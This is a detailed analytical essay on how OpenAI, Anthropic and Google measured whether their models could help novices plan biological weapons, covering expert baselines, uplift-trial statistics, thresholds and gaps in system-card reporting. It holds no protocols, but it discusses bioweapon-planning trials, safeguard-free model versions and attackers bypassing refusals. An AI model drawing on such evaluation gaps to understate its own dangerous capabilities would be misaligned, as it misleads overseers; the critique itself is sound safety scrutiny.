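In September, pre-mitigation o1-preview scored 69% on the tacit-knowledge test, 11 points below the expert consensus and 12 points above the expert median. A developer could accurately report that the model "underperforms the expert baseline" or that it "outperforms the expert baseline", depending on which baseline it used. The result is compatible with a rule-out argument only if the pass mark is the consensus, because the model exceeded the median.

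The right baseline depends on whose help the model would replace. OpenAI's high threshold concerned people with basic training, who are unlikely to know even one specialist willing to help them, let alone a panel. A model that knows more than the typical specialist may give them useful guidance even if a panel would outscore it, so the median expert score is the better pass mark for this threshold. Even the median may be too high, because a novice can learn plenty from someone who scores below it.

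Another weakness of the consensus score is that it depends on the size of the panel. Suppose each expert independently has a 57% chance of answering each question correctly, and the panel goes with the majority. A panel of five would score about 63%, a panel of 19 about 73%, and a panel of 35 about 80%. Real experts share some of their mistakes, which makes voting less useful, but when wrong votes are spread over several options, the right answer can win without a majority. Readers therefore can't infer from the 80% consensus score how many experts OpenAI tested. A developer can still raise a consensus baseline by adding people of the same ability, which makes the model look worse by comparison.

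On the web version of the o1 card, OpenAI labels the tacit-knowledge results "consensus@32", meaning a vote of 32 attempts per question, and the open-ended ProtocolQA results "pass@1", meaning single attempts. A single attempt is most naturally compared with an individual expert, so the fair baseline on ProtocolQA is the median expert score of 42%, and the models scored below it. On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI compared a vote of 32 attempts with the median individual, which favours the model.

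That advantage is probably small, so the finding that the models beat the median expert probably holds. The 2025 paper found that extra votes did not improve the scores of gpt-oss, a later OpenAI model, on the tacit-knowledge test. A model tends to repeat its mistakes across attempts, so pooling its answers helps less than pooling answers from different people.

### How far the additions answer Righetti

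The December card was a clear improvement as documentation. It gave expert scores for the tacit-knowledge test, which Righetti had complained were missing. It also included BioLP-Bench, which he had mentioned when he suggested looking at other troubleshooting tests.

The new ProtocolQA result is the best evidence for OpenAI's position. Models no longer appeared to match experts when they couldn't pick from a list of answers. This suggests that the multiple-choice version overstated o1-preview's ability, and that Righetti's strongest example was partly a product of the format. But making a test harder weakens the rule-out argument, which needs a test that is easier than the real task. Half of the 19 scientists scored 42% or less on the new version. Many of them could presumably still guide a beginner through an experiment, so a model that scores somewhat lower might be able to as well.

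The results of the other two tests with expert scores support Righetti's argument. He had speculated that a score of 69% on the tacit-knowledge test might already match experts, and it was well above the median expert's score. On BioLP-Bench, o1-preview scored within about two points of the experts' average. OpenAI described the models as "slightly" behind, which is not a clear failure. The human score on that benchmark may also be low for experts, because its creator had limited funds and tested graduate students.

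On the virology test, o1 scored 59%, 18 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI gave no human score. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* later reported that experts averaged 22% on a virology troubleshooting test with images. But people could select several options per question on that test, while o1 had to pick one, so the two scores aren't directly comparable and don't show whether o1 or the experts did better.

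Of the three December tests with expert scores, only the open-ended ProtocolQA gives real support for the claim that the models couldn't help non-experts. Righetti's judgment that the evidence was inconclusive still fits, and the fuller documentation makes it easier to defend.

Even the ProtocolQA result may not apply to the model that OpenAI released. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi cited posts by Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, saying that the company had run these evaluations on an earlier version that followed instructions less well. thezvi accused OpenAI of failing to disclose this, which goes slightly too far, because the card says that OpenAI tested a "near-final" o1. But the card gives no biology scores for the final model. In September, the final o1-preview had scored eight points higher than the near-final version on the original ProtocolQA. A similar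 improvement in December could have brought o1 closer to the median expert, or past it.

In the December card, OpenAI warned that its tests give only a lower bound on risk, because better prompting, further training or months of practice with a model might reveal more. thezvi replied that judging a model safe requires an upper bound. His logic is right, because a lower bound can show that a model has reached a threshold but can't rule that out. OpenAI nevertheless stated without qualification that its models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats".

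## Anthropic's weapons-acquisition planning trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, 2025

In the o1 cards, OpenAI stated that its models couldn't help non-experts make biological weapons, but it reported no new trial to support this. Anthropic did run trials with control groups for the models it released in the first half of 2025, and reported them in two system cards, one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and one for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, credits only Anthropic with such a trial, so it evidently leaves out OpenAI's trials from 2024.

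The May trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had, and Sonnet 4 without them. Anthropic also published enough numbers for readers to check part of its reasoning.

The 2025 trials tested planning on paper. Anthropic had run a hands-on trial in 2024, which it described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude.

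### The Claude 3.7 trials

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes two trials, one with Anthropic employees and one with outside participants from Sepal AI, a company that supplies specialist workers to AI developers. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other group also had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

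The outside participants averaged 24% without Claude and 50% with it. Anthropic's employees averaged 27% and 57%. Both uplift ratios come to about 2.1.

One employee using Claude scored 91%. But Anthropic reports that even the highest-scoring plan contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world, and that no participant in either group wrote a convincing plan without such mistakes. The scores therefore measure how much of a plan was right rather than whether it would work.

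Before the trials, Anthropic set two thresholds for the average score of the group that used Claude. An average of 80% would indicate that the model needed the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and an average below 50% would suggest that plans had errors in several key steps. The results fell between these thresholds, with the outside participants averaging exactly 50%.

Anthropic also used cut-offs for the uplift ratio. Its threat analysis suggested that a ratio of 5 or more in a realistic trial would mean significant additional risk, while 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed with a ratio of 2.1. Anthropic describes only the percentage marks as pre-registered, so readers can't tell whether it chose the ratio cut-offs before seeing the scores.

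The card doesn't give group sizes. A forum post, *Anthropic progress from our frontier red team*, calls the trials "small experiments". It adds that the outside participants had two preview versions of the model, one of which Anthropic had designed to refuse harmful requests less often. If the other version sometimes refused, the trial may have understated what the model could do. Anthropic did not repeat the trials on the model it released. Instead, it checked that the released model's scores on automated tests were in line with those of the version participants had used.

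### The Claude 4 trial

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes a similar trial with 8 to 10 people in each group. All the participants came from outside the company, through Sepal AI and another supplier, Mercor. They had up to two days to write their plans, and Deloitte again graded the results.

| Group | Average score | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
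| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant made at least one critical mistake, though Anthropic later wrote that the groups with Claude made substantially fewer than the control group. The Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one.

The two cards leave out different things:

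| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet card | Claude 4 card |
|---|---|---|
| People per group | Not stated | 8–10 |
| Time | 12 hours across two days | Up to two days, hours not stated |
| Participants | Anthropic employees; Sepal AI | Sepal AI and Mercor |
| Control scores | One for each trial | One for both models |
| Claude features available | Extended thinking | Extended thinking and Research tools |
| Percentage marks | 80% and 50%, both pre-registered | "Raw uplift" of 0.8 |
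| Ratio cut-offs | 5 and 2.8 | 5 and 2.8 |

In describing the trials, Anthropic doesn't mention participants' education or pay, random assignment, blind grading, or any rule against the control group using other AI tools. Elsewhere in both cards, it calls the participants novices without defining the word. OpenAI had covered most of these points in its January 2024 report without revealing anything dangerous.

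Anthropic also doesn't state whether it recruited a new control group for the Claude 4 trial or reused the earlier one, and the reported scores are consistent with either. The new control average of 25% is close to the previous 24% and 27%, but the ± figure is larger, and Deloitte had updated its rubric between the trials, so the same plans could have received different scores. If Anthropic reused the earlier control group, some of the measured uplift could reflect differences between the people it recruited in each round.

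### The updated rubric

Under the updated rubric, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift ratio fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. The Claude 4 card gives the new figure without the old one beside it. Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70 is lower than its predecessor's original ratio but higher than the regraded one. The regraded figure is the fairer comparison, but Anthropic doesn't explain what changed in the rubric, give the new scores behind the ratio, or specify whether the ratio covers its employees as well as the outside participants.

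Anthropic kept the same cut-offs even though the scale had changed. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion as it had raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, Opus 4's ratio would have been about 3.5, well above the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. The real increase might have been smaller, since scores can't rise indefinitely. But how strict a cut-off of 2.8 is depends on the rubric, and readers have seen neither one.

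### How the control score limits the ratio

If the highest possible score is 100%, an uplift ratio can't exceed 100 divided by the control group's percentage score. With the control group at 25%, the ratio could be at most 4, even if everyone with Claude wrote a perfect plan.

| Control score | Highest possible ratio | Ratio if Opus 4 users score 63% | Ratio if Sonnet 4 users score 42% | Score needed for 2.8 | Score needed for 5 |
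|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42% | 75% |
| 20% | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 56% | 100% |
| 25% | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 70% | 125% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 84% | 150% |

The same score from people with Opus 4 could therefore look acceptable or worrying depending on how well the control group did. With the Opus 4 group at 63%, the ratio between the two groups' scores exceeds 2.8 if the control average falls below 22.5%. In a control group of nine, one person scoring about 23 points lower would have reduced the average to that level.

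The choice of control conditions also matters because Anthropic aims to measure success relative to what people could achieve with 2023 tools. If the control group in 2025 had better search tools, including any with AI built in, it may have scored higher than a 2023 group would have, which would make the ratio too low.

The 2024 laboratory pilot had a related problem, because a small trial has little chance of detecting uplift when nearly everyone does well. If the control group had completed 80% of its tasks, for example, no model could have produced a ratio above 1.25.

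### Were the cut-offs "absurd"?

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that developers usually don't explain why their test results show that a model is safe. On his blog, AI Lab Watch, he called Anthropic's thresholds "absurd" in at least two cases, the uplift trial and a set of questions about biological weapons.

No group could have reached a ratio of 5 to its control group's score in any of the 2025 trials, since the control groups all scored 24% or more. Ho and Berg (2025) noticed the same problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. A fivefold increase on 25%, they wrote, would require a score of 125%. They allowed that this could make sense if scores can go above 100%, but Anthropic doesn't give the possible range. They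 accepted that some details of the rubric may be too dangerous to publish, but saw no such reason for withholding the range.

The Claude 4 card gives an alternative to the ratio of 5, "raw uplift ≥ 0.8". If this means a gain of 80 percentage points over the control group, it was also impossible, because the control group scored 25% and the total would be 105%. The Claude 3.7 card suggests a more sensible reading, since Anthropic's pre-registered threshold there was an average score of 80% for the group with the model, or 3.2 times the control group's score. That average was hard to reach but possible, and one participant had already scored 91%.

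On that reading, an average score of 70% or below in the Claude 4 trial put the ratio within Anthropic's acceptable range, and an average of 80% or above meant the model posed significant additional risk. "Absurd" is too strong a word for this pair of cut-offs. It is harder to assess whether 70% is a reasonable upper limit for the acceptable range, and nobody outside Anthropic and its partners can do so, because the answer depends on what a plan with that score contains.

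The ratios came from an analysis of realistic trials, but Anthropic applied them to written plans. It acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker proxy because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. It still kept a similar cut-off "to be conservative". Anthropic seems to have reasoned that planning is easier than acting, so a model that gives people little help with written plans should help them even less in carrying them out.

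That is not necessarily cautious, because the two ratios measure different things. Risk depends on how often a whole attempt succeeds, while the rubric gives credit for parts of a plan. For example, a plan might have three independent steps that must all be right. If people get each step right 25% of the time with the internet alone and 63% of the time with Claude, matching the average scores in the Opus 4 trial, the whole plan works 1.6% of the time without Claude and 25% of the time with it. Claude then makes success 16 times as likely, although the average score is only 2.5 times as high.

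Real plans are more complicated, and a model might help with the easy steps but not with the hardest one, so a large gain in score could mean no gain in success. This possibility is serious because every participant made a critical mistake. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into real uplift and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. Without a description of that model, readers can't tell whether a score ratio of 2.8 is cautious.

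Stein-Perlman's criticism is stronger for the other test he named. Anthropic asked its models 33 questions about biological weapons and compared their answers with those of people with relevant PhDs. To reach the cut-off, a model had to match or beat the experts on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27. If ties are rare, a model as good as the experts would match or beat them on about half the questions and would reach 27 by luck about once in 6,000 attempts. Such a model could still give a novice valuable advice, so a score below 27 doesn't rule out the danger. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17 questions.

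A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended very high thresholds, arguing that models look more useful in tests than they are in practice because current tests don't require them to remember a long project or learn continuously. That's a fair reason to require more than a good test score before declaring a model dangerous. But the commenter couldn't see why, by this reasoning, Anthropic had treated one of its two new models as potentially dangerous and the other as safe.

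### Stronger safeguards for Opus 4, but not for Sonnet 4

Anthropic had released all its earlier models under its baseline safeguards, ASL-2. ASL-3 adds tighter security against model theft. It also adds systems that monitor conversations in real time, which at first blocked only a narrow range of information about biological weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that, under the company's policy at the time, a model needed the higher level of protection if it had reached a capability threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

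This rule helps to explain why Anthropic did so for Opus 4, even though the model's ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 threshold. Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close" to the threshold that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3. It didn't state how large a margin would have been enough to rule it out. In February it had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a ratio of about 2.1 under the old rubric, to be far enough below the threshold.

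Statistical uncertainty could have supplied that margin, but Anthropic doesn't define the ± figures where it reports the scores. They might be standard deviations, which show how much individual participants differed, or 95% confidence intervals for the group averages. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the ratios under each reading, assuming nine people per group:

| Meaning of ± | Opus 4 ratio | Sonnet 4 ratio |
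|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between participants | 1.7 to 3.8 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 1.5 to 4.3 | 1.0 to 2.9 |

If the figures are standard deviations, the trial supports Anthropic's decision, because a ratio above 2.8 is plausible for Opus 4 but not for Sonnet 4. If they are confidence intervals, Sonnet 4's range also extends slightly past 2.8. Opus 4 clearly helped people write better plans on either reading, but the trial was too small to measure the effect precisely.

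The 50% mark from February would also have separated the new models, since Opus 4's users averaged 63% and Sonnet 4's averaged 42%. However, Anthropic set that mark before Deloitte updated the rubric, and doesn't mention it in its account of the Claude 4 trial.

Besides the trial, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites Opus 4's stronger performance on virus acquisition tasks, its better use of tools, and more concerning results when experts probed it. Some outside testers reported that the model performed "qualitatively differently" from any they had tested before.

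The same report gives another reason, unrelated to Opus 4's results. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before it needed them and to start learning how to improve them. Anthropic might therefore have applied them to Opus 4 even if the uplift ratio had been lower.

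Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying ASL-3 to Opus 4. They didn't think the available tests provided strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they agreed that the tests couldn't rule it out, which was sufficient for applying ASL-3 under Anthropic's rule.

In a later post, Stein-Perlman distinguished between showing that a system lacks dangerous capabilities and showing that it's safe even if it has them. Anthropic could make the second argument for Opus 4 by relying on its new safeguards, but Sonnet 4 needed stronger evidence because Anthropic had to show that the dangerous capability was absent.

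The ratio of 1.70 is reasonable evidence for that, but it came from a version of the model probably weaker than the released one. Anthropic's other tests were less reassuring. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would rule out the need for ASL-3, a score above 80% would point to it, and anything in between would require more evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic wrote that it "remains below our rule-in threshold", which is true, but the scores were also too high to rule out the need for ASL-3. On a virology benchmark, Sonnet 4 also exceeded Anthropic's threshold, which was the average expert score.

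Anthropic explained that Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and remained clearly behind Opus 4. Deloitte's experts probed the models and agreed with both comparisons. But Stein-Perlman objected that being less capable than Opus 4 doesn't mean Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous capabilities. He's right, particularly since Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Sonnet 4 could be well behind Opus 4 and still be too close to the threshold.

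Readers can follow Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 from the published material, but not its decision on Sonnet 4. Anthropic doesn't explain how it weighed the uplift trial against the virology results, or what result would have led it to put stronger safeguards on Sonnet 4. It withholds some thresholds and results as sensitive, though it shares its complete assessment with outside partners who test its models. It described the Sonnet 4 trial results as "initial" and planned further testing, which it didn't expect to change its decision.

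## Expert baselines in the o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports, spring 2025

Anthropic reported its Claude 4 uplift trial alongside many benchmark tests. OpenAI and Google relied more heavily on benchmarks for their leading models that spring, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither company reported a trial with a control group for its model, and both concluded that the model was below the threshold for serious help with biological weapons.

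### How the reports compare with STREAM

Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti compared the three companies' spring reports with STREAM, the reporting standard that all three of them had helped to write. They published the results in October 2025 as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

The reviewers chose one report per company from the most detailed available: OpenAI's o3 card of April 16, 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 card of May 22, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro card of June 27. For every chemical or biological benchmark in each report, they gave the developer full, partial or no credit on each applicable criterion.

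Two of the researchers scored most of the tests independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. They were short of time for Google's report, so only one did the initial scoring, though all three discussed it afterwards. They sent their findings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the scores.

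STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, which leaves 23. For instance, a test has either human or automated graders, and it either has a human baseline or lacks one. For 16 of the 23, at least one test in the reports earned partial or full credit, and for eight of those, at least one test earned full credit. No test earned any credit on the other seven.

Individual tests scored much lower than this combined best. Reed and colleagues found that OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its open-ended version of ProtocolQA, the test of faulty laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions about biological threats. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, for a set of tests from LAB-Bench, and Google's best was 5 of 19. The researchers may have swapped the totals of 20 and 23, because STREAM's grading criteria apply to open-ended tests like OpenAI's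 ProtocolQA and not to multiple-choice tests like LAB-Bench, so OpenAI should have the higher total. Either way, both companies met about half of the applicable criteria on these two entries.

These counts are only a rough guide. They mix partial with full credit and give every criterion the same weight, so a missing expert score lowers the count no more than a missing estimate of how long the developer's staff had to consider the results. Five of the criteria apply to the whole report, so every test in a report gets the same result on them. The counts also leave out Anthropic's uplift trial, which falls outside STREAM's scope.

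The people who scored the reports also wrote the standard, and they applied it to reports that came out before it existed. They acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores, and that three reports from one spring may not represent the industry. These limitations cast more doubt on the counts than on the specific omissions they found, since anyone can check whether a report includes an expert score.

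Anthropic's best-documented tests may have been poor evidence. Stein-Perlman noted on AI Lab Watch that Anthropic had called its LAB-Bench evaluation saturated in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card and no longer treated it as a valid way to rule out danger. Three months later, in the Claude 4 card, the company reported that its models scored below the threshold but didn't mention its earlier judgment.

### What no report included

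The seven unmet criteria included an example question, full details of how the developer got the best performance from its model, and what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Anthropic described the 33 private questions on which it compared Claude with experts as covering "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Reed and colleagues pointed out that readers can't tell from this whether the questions ask for facts or plans, or whether a good answer is a broad summary or a detailed technical account. An example question could help readers interpret the comparison, because a model that matches a specialist's memory for facts is less worrying than one that matches a specialist's planning. Developers can give an example without revealing dangerous details, since OpenAI's January 2024 write-up included test material with the dangerous parts removed.

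Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI's framework refers to "indicative thresholds" that the company sets in advance, but neither company explained what combination of results would have led to a different decision. The researchers accepted that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They asked only for an indicative list of worrying results, which a developer could publish beforehand and later revise.

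### The missing experts in Google's report

Google's framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons if it can significantly assist "a low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties, compared with not using generative AI. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated in May, concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached this level.

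Google used two kinds of internal test. One consisted of multiple-choice questions, which Google said rested on the assumption that a model unable to answer them properly is less likely to be able to cause severe harm (the rule-out argument).

Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests and compared them only with those of earlier Gemini models. Three of the tests came from LAB-Bench, two from WMDP (a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction), and one was a virology test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores that other researchers had published, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest.

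Their reconstruction has weaknesses. The experts took a harder form of the virology test than the model did, which makes the model look better. The range that counts as "within the margin of error" also varies widely with the length of the test. A score of 50% has a 95% margin of about 17 points either way on 33 questions, the number OpenAI used for Cloning Scenarios, but less than 3 points on the 1,273 biology questions that Ho and Berg report for WMDP. Even without the virology test, though, the model beat experts on at least two of the remaining five tests and clearly failed none of them.

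By Google's own reasoning, the multiple-choice results could not support its conclusion. Google's chart obscured this because it compared the newest model with earlier Gemini models, which can only show whether the newest one is better. A developer could release a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and pass the level of a human expert without any single improvement looking alarming.

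Google therefore based its conclusion on its other kind of test, open-ended questions about separate steps of a longer process. Domain experts assessed the answers qualitatively. Google reported that the model gave accurate, detailed technical information and "incremental uplift" over searching the internet, but did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages."

That standard is stricter than Google's definition. A model could substantially increase someone's chance of success without helping consistently or completely at the difficult stages. OpenAI had similarly substituted a stricter standard in its o1 cards when it argued that models can't replace hands-on laboratory skills. Google may have had good evidence that its model didn't meet its actual definition, but it published no scores for the open-ended questions, and it based its claim about uplift over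 internet search on expert judgement rather than a control group.

The internal open-ended tests also left out chemistry. Google wrote that outside testers covered chemistry, but it reported only its internal results. It based its conclusions about weapons on tests of the March version of the model. It did not repeat those tests on the updated version released in May because it thought the March results made the update unlikely to reach the threshold.

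To guard against misjudging such cases, Google sets alert thresholds well below each critical capability level and treats reaching one as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the threshold for cyberattacks, and Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. The model evidently did not reach the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but Google doesn't state where that threshold is. If a model can match experts on six tests without reaching it, then the threshold either requires better than expert scores or depends mainly on the open-ended questions.

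Stein-Perlman complained that he couldn't tell whether Google thought its model was weaker than a human expert, safe even if it was stronger, or both. His complaint is fair. The published expert scores conflict with the claim that the model was weaker, at least on these six tests. The model may be safe even if it was stronger, but Google would have to argue for that.

A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists "AI (& human) baselines" for Google's report and rates its level of detail as moderate, compared with high for Anthropic's Claude 4 report. Stein-Perlman, and separately Reed and colleagues, found no human comparison for these tests, which is hard to reconcile with the table's mention of human baselines. Google could have added a comparison with little effort, since the expert scores were already public.

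### The virology test in all three reports

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks how to fix problems in virology experiments, and some of its questions include images. OpenAI had used an early version in its o1 card without giving a human score. In spring 2025 all three companies reported results on some version of the test:

| | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of answer | Choose one option | Choose every correct option | Choose one option |
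| Human score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence intervals | No | No | Yes |

No report gave both a human score and labelled confidence intervals. The companies' results aren't comparable because the answer formats differed, and because OpenAI and Google used a slightly different set of questions from SecureBio's final version.

The answer format affected whether o3 showed improvement over the older o1. In the single-answer format, both models scored 59%, which suggests that OpenAI's models had made no progress in virology since December. SecureBio later tested both in the format it recommends, where a model must identify every correct option and gets no partial credit. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% in that format.

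The harder form can turn a small gain in knowledge into a visible gain in score. Suppose each question has six statements, and a model judges each one independently. A model that judges 84% of statements correctly will get all six right on about 35% of the questions, and one that judges 87% correctly will do so on about 43%. In the single-answer form, the model needs to recognise only one correct option, so a small gain may make no difference to its score.

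Chance may also partly explain the tie. OpenAI used 350 questions, and if the two models' errors were independent, the 95% margin on the difference between their scores would be about 7 points either way, so a tie is compatible with a modest real improvement. The nine-point gap in the harder form is less likely to be due to chance, assuming the final version had a similar number of questions.

OpenAI disclosed that it used the single-answer form. SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI could not have told readers that it was departing from that method. But it could have warned them that the single-answer form might hide differences between strong models. The researchers praised OpenAI for similarly explaining the effect of switching ProtocolQA to open-ended questions.

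The comparison with people also depends on the answer form. OpenAI (2025) gives an average human score of 40% in the o3 card, while OpenAI's later paper on open-weight models gives an expert average of 22% for the harder form, which has several correct answers. In the single-answer form, o1 scored 59%, about one and a half times the 40% average. In the harder form, o3 scored 44%, twice the expert average. OpenAI doesn't describe the people behind the 40% where it reports that score, or confirm that they answered in the single-answer form. If they did, the figure provides the human baseline missing from the December card, and o1 had already outscored the average person tested by 19 points.

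The harder form of the test also left more room for later models to improve. SecureBio has since reported that an unreleased OpenAI model scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who took the test.

### Stein-Perlman's argument about o3

OpenAI concluded that o3 did not reach its High threshold, which concerns help for novices. It said o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. It also said several of its biology tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, and it expected them to cross the threshold soon.

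Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI never explained how it had decided which side of the threshold o3 was on. OpenAI described the first of the four tests it reported as approaching saturation, and by his account o3 matched or substantially outperformed experts on the other three. He thought these results seemed to suggest dangerous capabilities and certainly didn't rule them out. He also criticised OpenAI for not stating what results would have changed its conclusion.

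His summary of the scores is too strong, as OpenAI's own account of the tests shows:

| Test | How o3 compared with people |
|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | No human score; OpenAI thought the test was "reaching saturation" |
| Virology troubleshooting | Above the average human score |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Below the expert consensus; one version above the median expert |
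| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Below the expert consensus; above the 80th-percentile expert |

A research version of o3 with internet access, trained to answer unsafe requests, beat the median expert on ProtocolQA. The other versions scored below the median expert.

That one exception matters, though, because someone who got around o3's safeguards would be using something close to that version. OpenAI warned that a model with internet access might find a test's answers online instead of working them out, and that online discussion of ProtocolQA might have contaminated the results even if the model couldn't look up the answers directly. The score may therefore exaggerate how well o3 reasons about unfamiliar protocols, but an attacker working from a published protocol would still benefit if the model found the right correction online.

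Stein-Perlman's main objection still holds after these corrections, because ruling out a capability requires the model to clearly fail the tests for it. On the tacit-knowledge test, o3 outperformed four out of five experts and failed only if the pass mark was the experts' pooled answer. It passed the virology test by the only human baseline OpenAI gave. ProtocolQA was the best evidence for OpenAI's conclusion, but the result depended on which version of the model OpenAI tested.

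Readers can't tell from the phrase "on the cusp" how close o3 was to High, or which test result kept it below that level. OpenAI had already used the phrase in its card for deep research, an earlier system that searches the web and writes reports, so repeating it for o3 didn't show whether the gap had narrowed.

The versions of o3 that OpenAI prepared for release consistently refused the operational planning questions in its long-form test, and the card described further safeguards. OpenAI could argue that these measures reduced the risk, but it didn't base its conclusion on them. Because it judged o3 to be below High, its framework did not require a Safeguards Report, in which it would have had to show that the protections were good enough.

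### Do expert-level scores indicate danger?

The most serious reply to Stein-Perlman is that benchmarks overstate how useful models are in practice, and some of the results support it. Every model in OpenAI's virology comparison scored above the average person, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated low risk for biological threats in 2024. So beating people on this test can't be strong evidence that a model is dangerous.

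By mid-2025, Ho and Berg had found that models outscored experts on most public multiple-choice tests related to biological risk. A member of SecureBio's AI team made a similar observation in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* and considered many of the tests nearly saturated.

This reply weakens Stein-Perlman's suggestion that o3 probably had dangerous capabilities, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI's and Google's models were safe. The commenter who defended Anthropic's high thresholds argued that current tests are "basically worthless as capability markers". If that is true, a low score shouldn't reassure anyone either. A developer that discounts high scores because the tests are unrealistic needs other evidence, such as an uplift trial with novices, to show that its model is below the threshold.

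Benchmarks can also understate a model's ability. Stein-Perlman gives the example of a Meta model that scored 5% on a set of cyber tests before other researchers raised its score to 100% by drawing out its abilities more effectively. OpenAI repeated in the o3 card that its own results were only a lower bound. Neither OpenAI nor Google estimated how far this understatement might offset the ways benchmarks overstate ability.

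External testing might have supplied some of the missing evidence. OpenAI gave the US and UK government AI institutes early access to o3, and both examined its biological capabilities. In the card's section on outside assessments, OpenAI summarised three other organisations' findings on autonomy, deception and cyberattacks, but for the two institutes it listed only the subjects they had tested. Readers could not tell from the card whether either institute agreed that o3 was below High.

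## OpenAI and Google DeepMind reports from July 2025 to late 2026

On July 17, 2025, three months after judging o3 to be just below its High threshold in biology, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for the user. OpenAI treated it as High and stopped trying to show that its best models were below the threshold. It has also treated GPT-5 and later flagship models as High, up to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

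OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls the rating precautionary and says the company lacks "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks later, has almost the same wording.

### Why OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent above o3

OpenAI based its decision on an incremental improvement over models that were already "on the cusp". It reasoned that each recent gain might look minor, but enough of them could put a model over the threshold.

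The comparisons with human scores gave little reason to treat ChatGPT agent differently from o3. On the virology test, a version of ChatGPT agent without refusals scored no higher than earlier models, which had already beaten the average person tested. On the open-ended ProtocolQA, ChatGPT agent scored higher than any other model but still below the median expert's 42%. On the tacit-knowledge test, it scored between the 80th-percentile expert (63%) and the experts' pooled answers (80%), as o3 had.

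OpenAI also lowered an earlier o3 result. In April, a research version of o3 with internet access had scored 43% on ProtocolQA, one point above the median expert. After OpenAI did more work to remove contamination, that version scored below the median too. This revision removed the strongest ProtocolQA evidence against o3's rating, and it appeared in the same card in which OpenAI raised the rating for o3's successor.

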